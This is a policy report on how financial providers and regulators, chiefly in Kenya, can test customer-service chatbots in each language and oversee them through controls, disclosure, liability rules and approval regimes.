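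Two other measures come from ordinary company records. One is repeat contacts, the share of customers who contact the company again about the same problem within, say, seven days. The count should include phone calls and visits to agents, since a customer who got a useless answer on WhatsApp may well phone instead. The count will miss customers who gave up and those who believed a wrong answer and never found out it was wrong.

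A low handoff rate in a language, like a high resolution rate, can mean either that the chatbot solves problems or that it doesn't understand requests for a person. To tell which is true in Hausa, reviewers can count how many customers in the Hausa sample asked for a person and how many of them reached an agent who spoke Hausa. They can also count customers who started in Hausa and switched to English.

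The provider should repeat the full test after any change to the model, its instructions, the help pages or the speech recognition. In a later round of tests on the coffee chatbot, reviewers found that some faults the company had fixed had returned. Running the same cards on the old and new versions makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose an update changes the result on 24 of 435 cards, with 18 newly wrong and six newly right. Accuracy falls by less than three percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if the update made no real difference. Testers should also read the 18 newly wrong cards, because a new error about reversals matters more than one about opening hours.

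### Cost and where a small provider can start

Paying people for their time is likely to be the main cost. If two speakers each grade 435 answers and a third settles the quarter on which they disagree, they will make about 980 judgements. At two minutes each, this takes around 33 hours for one version of each card in one language, not counting the time to write the questions. Model judges cost money too. *AfriGuard* graded answers from only ten models because judging more would have been too expensive.

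Finding qualified reviewers may be harder than paying them. Most languages in the institutes' conversation test had only a few reviewers, even though governments organised it. *AfriGuard* paid its native speakers more than the average daily wage in their countries and offered them training, breaks and support because some of the material was disturbing. Questions about fees don't need such precautions, and a provider's bilingual customer-care staff could grade the answers well because they know both the language and the rules. But staff are used to the company's wording, so a few customers should also say whether they understood the answers.

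A small provider can learn a lot from 50 cards in its most common language after English. Most of the cards should cover mistaken transfers, fraud and locked accounts, and two staff members can test them by text and by voice in a few days. If ten answers are wrong, the true failure rate is probably between 11% and 33%, and there is no point in testing hundreds more cards before fixing the chatbot. If none are wrong, the rate could still be as high as about 6%. That might be acceptable for questions about opening hours, so the provider could let the chatbot answer those and send anything involving lost money to a person. It could also add cards each month based on customers' questions.

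## Oversight by providers and regulators

Testing a chatbot protects customers only if someone acts on the results. If a chatbot passes a test in Swahili but fails it in Luo, the provider has to decide what the chatbot may still do for Luo speakers. The regulator has to decide whether to leave that choice to the provider.

### Controls inside the provider

A provider can combine five controls, each of which stops some failures and misses others.

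| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the chatbot may do in each language | Mistaken transfers in a language it handles badly | Wrong answers, and messages with the wrong language label |
| Fixed wording for high-stakes answers | Invented deadlines and fees | A correct text sent in reply to the wrong question |
| Confirmation before money moves | Misheard amounts and needless transfers | Bad advice, and scams in which the customer approves the payment |
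| Handoff to someone who speaks the language | Deflections and over-refusals in urgent cases | Customers whose request for a person the chatbot doesn't recognise |
| A named owner for each language's results | Known problems that nobody fixes | Problems that no test or sample finds |

**Limits by language** treat each language as a separate launch. A chatbot could begin by answering general questions in Luo, give account balances after passing a test on them, and start reversals or transfers only after passing harder tests. The ordinary software that carries out function calls should enforce the limits, because a model that misinterprets Luo may also misapply an instruction about Luo speakers. This software still depends on correct language labels. If a tenth of Luo messages are labelled as Swahili, the Luo limits will not apply to them. Customers could choose a language once and have the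 system remember it. When the language is uncertain, the system could apply the limits for whichever likely language the chatbot handles worst, but customers who mix languages would then lose functions more often.

Fixed wording suits questions about reversals, fraud, lost phones and PINs. Staff write the answers, native speakers check them, and the model only chooses which one to send. Customers who can't read need recorded versions. Twenty answers in eight languages make 160 texts, and a change in the reversal rules could make all eight versions of an answer wrong at once. The chatbot should stop sending an outdated text until someone has updated it. Careful wording can also limit the harm when the model chooses the wrong answer. If every answer about reversals begins by telling customers not to send money or share a PIN because of a phone call, a fraud victim who receives one by mistake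 still gets the most urgent advice.

Confirmation works only if the customer understands it. For customers who cannot read the screen, a voice chatbot can read the amount and the recipient's name aloud in their language. In Wolof, it should give the amount in both francs and *dërëm*, since "five thousand" can mean 5,000 *dërëm*, which is 25,000 francs. Even a confirmation the customer understands does not protect someone whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay, because the name and amount are the ones the customer expects.

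**Handoff** to a person who speaks the customer's language is expensive for small languages. Keeping one Luo speaker available around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time jobs, even if only a few urgent cases arrive each day. Several providers could share the speakers, or a provider could promise a quick callback at night. Customers should also be able to reach a person by pressing a fixed key, such as 0, which works whether or not the chatbot understands them.

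**A named owner** must have the power to switch functions off. Kevin Mutiso, who chairs an association of Kenyan digital lenders, makes a similar proposal for credit scoring in an opinion article, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), where every model in use would have a named person who reports to the board. For a chatbot, one owner per model is probably too few, because that person could meet an overall target while results in Luo got worse. An owner whose bonus depends on usage would also be reluctant to switch anything off.

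Small lenders that buy a ready-made chatbot depend on the vendor for much of this. Mutiso says lenders should demand a description of the training data, error rates by customer segment, evidence of bias testing and an audit log that outsiders can read. Chatbot buyers could ask for the same things and treat each language as a segment, so that they know before signing whether the vendor has measured the error rate in Hausa, for example.

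### Kenya's draft consumer protection rules

In March 2026, Kenya's central bank and six other regulators issued *The Financial Consumer Protection Framework for Kenya (Draft)* (Central Bank of Kenya, 2026). It covers every financial provider that any of the seven licenses, and its definition of an account includes electronic wallets. The regulators accepted comments until 28 April, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Public Notice* (2026).

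Each regulator would revise its own rules to match the framework, which would not bind providers directly. Until then, the regulators expect providers to work towards the new standards. The table shows the parts of the framework that matter most for chatbots.

| Subject | What providers would have to do | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Assess possible harm before launch, and test that outcomes are "objective and consistent" | Whether they must test each language |
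| Disclosure | Identify features that use an algorithm to make a decision | Whether answering a question counts as a decision |
| Human contact | Say where customers can get help, and accept complaints by phone | Whether a customer can insist on a person during a chat |
| Complaints | Give each complaint a reference number, and explain the outcome | Whether a complaint in Luo gets a reply in Luo |
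| Wrong answers | Avoid misleading conduct, and accept liability for anyone acting on their behalf | When a customer gets compensation for a chatbot's mistake |
| Language | Avoid unreasonable discrimination based on language, and explain products in "plain language" | How well a service must work in each language |

The draft neither sets a standard for performance in a particular language nor requires providers to report it. A regulator could argue that outcomes are not consistent if Luo speakers get twice as many wrong answers as English speakers. A provider could reply that "consistent" only means treating the same request the same way each time. "Plain language" is also open to argument. The definition requires wording that the target audience can easily understand, which English is not for many Luo speakers, but the rest concerns jargon, brevity and organisation. The draft lets the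 regulators issue joint guidance, and they could use it to settle both questions in a few sentences.

The ban on discrimination is also hard to apply. A provider might say that the gap comes from a shortage of Luo text and Luo speakers can phone instead. It might also decide that offering no Luo service is legally safer than offering a poor one.

The complaint rules would work badly if the chatbot didn't recognise a complaint. The draft defines a complaint as an expression of dissatisfaction that a consumer submits, so a Luo message saying that money has disappeared and nobody has helped would probably count. If the chatbot deflects it, the customer gets no reference number, and the case is missing from the quarterly report to the provider's board. The draft requires a complaint record to contain eight things, including the date, the details and the decision. Adding the customer's language,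 which is not on the list, would be one of the easiest improvements the regulators could make.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer to reverse a transfer in the app, when the transfer can only be reversed by forwarding a message. By the time the customer discovers the mistake, the recipient has withdrawn the money.

The Kenyan draft would make a provider liable for the acts of its "representatives", defined as persons, such as employees, agents and contractors. A chatbot is not a person, although the company that supplies it may be a contractor. A simpler argument is that the chatbot's messages are the provider's own statements, so the ban on misleading conduct applies to them. The draft partly supports this view, because its rules on digital platforms apply even when another company runs the platform.

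The customer would still have to show that the answer caused the loss. If the recipient withdrew the money within a minute, correct advice would not have helped.

Mistakes in the payment itself are easier to prove. If a customer says a payment was a mistake and the provider disagrees, the draft would require the provider to prove the payment was correct. The provider would also have to help the customer seek a reversal, but would not have to guarantee a refund. Putting the burden of proof on the provider would matter for voice chatbots because callers have no written record of what they asked for.

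A provider can meet that burden only if it keeps records, which conflicts with privacy. Chua and colleagues write that Ryt Bank's assistant in Malaysia discards the customer's messages and the details it extracted from them when a session ends, which leaves less for a thief to steal. They also describe an audit trail, but if it lacks the original message, the bank could show that a customer approved RM5,000 but not whether the customer had asked for RM500. A reasonable compromise would be to keep conversations that led to a payment or a complaint for as long as the customer can dispute them, and to delete the rest sooner.

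### Other Kenyan rules, in force and planned

Kenya already has binding rules on customer service. The payment regulations in Central Bank of Kenya (2014), which cover electronic money, include provisions on disclosure, customer care and complaints. They predate chatbots that write their own answers. Commercial banks must also acknowledge a complaint within 48 hours and undertake to resolve it within seven days, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Resolution of Customer Complaints in the Banking Sector* (2023). That is fast enough for a disputed fee, but money sent to a wrong number may be gone long before the bank acknowledges the complaint.

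Data protection law covers some chatbot errors. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) explains the duties of anyone who uses AI to process personal data in Kenya and describes itself as a minimum standard. It treats AI outputs about an identifiable person as personal data, and accuracy is one of the principles it applies. Data protection law therefore applies when a chatbot gives a customer the wrong balance, but probably not when it gives the wrong reversal deadline, because the deadline is the same for everyone.

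The law also protects people against decisions that a machine makes alone. A chatbot that freezes an account or rejects a reversal without involving staff might be making such a decision, while one that explains a fee probably isn't. The commissioner's examples of high-risk uses include credit scoring and healthcare but not customer support. The guidance also cites the constitution, which entitles consumers to redress, including compensation, for loss or injury from defective services. This right is broad, but someone who has lost a few dollars is unlikely to go to court.

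More rules are on the way:

- **Fraud compensation.** In September 2025, the central bank planned to introduce compensation guidelines for victims of digital fraud by the end of 2026, as reported by Wanjiku (2025), in *CBK sets timeline for digital fraud compensation rules*. A useful test of the final text will be whether a victim loses compensation for reporting late because a chatbot misunderstood the first report.
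- **Guidance on AI in finance.** The central bank is also finalising its first guidance note on AI, according to Business Today's *CBK sets new tone for responsible AI*. In a survey, 93% of institutions had asked for one, and they wanted clarity on incident reporting, among other things. If a wrong answer in Hausa or Luo counted as an incident, the central bank would learn of problems that customers never report.
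- **A new payments law.** A National Payment System Bill went out for consultation on 21 September 2026, according to RegAlert's *Payments regulation in Kenya*. It applies to issuers of electronic money, so it is another place where the government could require results by language.

Kamau Thugge, governor of the Central Bank of Kenya, said that responsibility for credit decisions must stay with banks "and not algorithms", according to Citizen Digital's *Banks urged to move beyond collateral as AI reshapes lending*. If the same principle applied to customer service, a provider could not blame its model for a wrong answer.

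The central bank is testing a new chatbot and considering AI agents for payments, with human oversight, according to a November news report, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). It could publish how well its chatbot performs in English, Swahili and other languages before asking providers to do the same. This would show whether such reporting is practical and give small providers an example to copy.

### Nigeria, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates

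Nigeria has gone further than Kenya in requiring tests of AI, but for a different purpose, preventing money laundering. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Baseline Standards for Automated Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Solutions* (2026) bind financial institutions, which had three months to submit implementation plans. Institutions that use AI for this work must have it independently tested every year for accuracy, bias and loss of performance over time, according to Finance Magnates' *AI Joins Africa’s Rulebook as Nigeria Orders Automated AML*. The central bank will also inspect how they use the systems.

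The standards cover software that looks for suspicious payments, so they don't apply to a chatbot that explains fees in Hausa. But they show that an African central bank is willing to order regular, independent tests of AI models. It could extend these tests to customer service, with a separate result for each major language. The closest equivalent for AI in general, the central bank's report of 2 February 2026, only encourages fintech companies to adopt ethical and transparent AI practices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Nigeria*.

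Nigeria has also drafted rules on fraud in which customers are tricked into making payments themselves. The 2025 draft from the Central Bank of Nigeria includes sections on dispute resolution, regular reporting by institutions and sanctions. A confirmation screen can't stop this type of fraud, so rules on who bears the loss matter more than they do when a chatbot mishears an amount.

Chua and colleagues write that Malaysia's rules require an explicit action by the customer for every transfer, so a chatbot can't move money on its own. They describe the assistant as approved by the regulator but don't say whether the approval involved separate tests in Malay, English and Chinese.

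On 23 February 2026, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates announced AI guidance that builds on its existing rules (CBUAE, 2026). Marie Chowdhry of the law firm Pinsent Masons interprets it to mean that decisions made with AI should meet the same standards of fairness as traditional ones. On this view, a bank that gives a customer the wrong deadline treats the customer equally badly whether a person or a chatbot wrote the message.

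### Choices for regulators

**Relying on existing consumer law** is the simplest choice. Many countries already have rules against misleading customers, and these apply to any technology and don't delay new services. But they depend on complaints, and many customers misled by a chatbot never complain.

Providers also have little financial incentive to test their chatbots. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot's wrong answers cost customers $9,700 per 100,000 enquiries, and the provider compensates them for 5% of that loss. The provider would pay only $485.

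**Reporting results by language** would let customers, journalists and companies shopping for a chatbot see that a service with 94% accuracy overall gets only 70% in Ndebele. It would cost little for providers that already test each language. The main objection is that providers would choose easy questions or define accuracy generously, as some may already do with "understanding rates". Common definitions and a shared set of test situations would help, as long as some of the questions stayed secret. Another objection is that fraudsters could use a public table of weak safety filters to choose which language to use. Providers could publish accuracy and handoff rates, but give results on harmful requests only to the regulator.

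Providers might also stop listing a language to avoid publishing a bad score, even though their chatbots still answer in it. The duty to report should therefore depend on the languages customers use, not the ones the provider advertises.

**Approval before launch** is the only one of the four choices that can prevent the first loss, but it is also the slowest. Econet planned to release two versions of its Ndebele chatbot within a few months, and a company that rents a model may not control when the vendor updates it. If each change needs approval, providers may put off fixing known errors.

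The regulator's workload would be large but feasible. If ten providers each submitted four versions a year in five languages, the regulator would have 200 tests to grade. At about 33 hours each, these would take 6,600 hours a year, or between three and four full-time jobs spread over five languages. Requiring approval is easiest to justify for functions that move money or block accounts, where a mistake can be costly and a delay of a few weeks does little harm. It would not be worth the time for answers about opening hours.

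**Testing by the regulator** avoids that delay. Its staff, or people it hires, could pose as ordinary customers and ask every provider's chatbot the same unpublished questions. Kenya's draft provides for targeted inspections and lets regulators ask for data on customer interactions. Small tests would find serious failures, such as a chatbot that can't recognise a fraud report in Kikuyu, but they couldn't reliably rank two providers whose results are close. The results could also be out of date after a chatbot's next update.

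These four measures work best together. Reporting by language should come first, because without it a regulator can't tell where to send its testers or which functions need approval. It also requires the fewest new powers. Consumer law would still be needed because it is the only one of the four that compensates individual customers.

### The risk of leaving small languages without a service

The most serious objection to strict rules is that providers may respond by dropping small languages. A test costs about the same however many enquiries a language gets, so a $1,000 test works out at a dollar per enquiry for a language with a thousand enquiries a year and a tenth of a cent for one with a million. A provider that has to pass the same test in every language would keep Swahili but might drop Luo.

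Mutiso similarly argues that, in credit, putting the same burden on a simple scorecard as on an opaque system slows financial inclusion without protecting anyone. He also says that licensed lenders want higher standards because the standard is "their moat". Rules that established companies support are therefore a reason for caution, since a small company serving one neglected language may be the least able to afford to comply.

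Exempting small languages would leave their speakers with the least protection, even though chatbots tend to make the most mistakes in those languages. A better approach would be to vary the rules by what the chatbot does. In a language that has had little testing, it could explain fees and opening hours, warn customers that it makes more mistakes in that language, and pass anything about lost money to a person, but it could not make transfers. A regulator could promise not to treat a provider's weaker service as discrimination if the provider published its results and kept to these limits. This would remove the incentive to offer no service in those languages.

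Sharing the cost of testing would also help. A regulator, an industry body or a university could pay native speakers to write and record one set of Luo test questions for all providers. Each provider would then only need to add its own fees and rules and pay for the grading.
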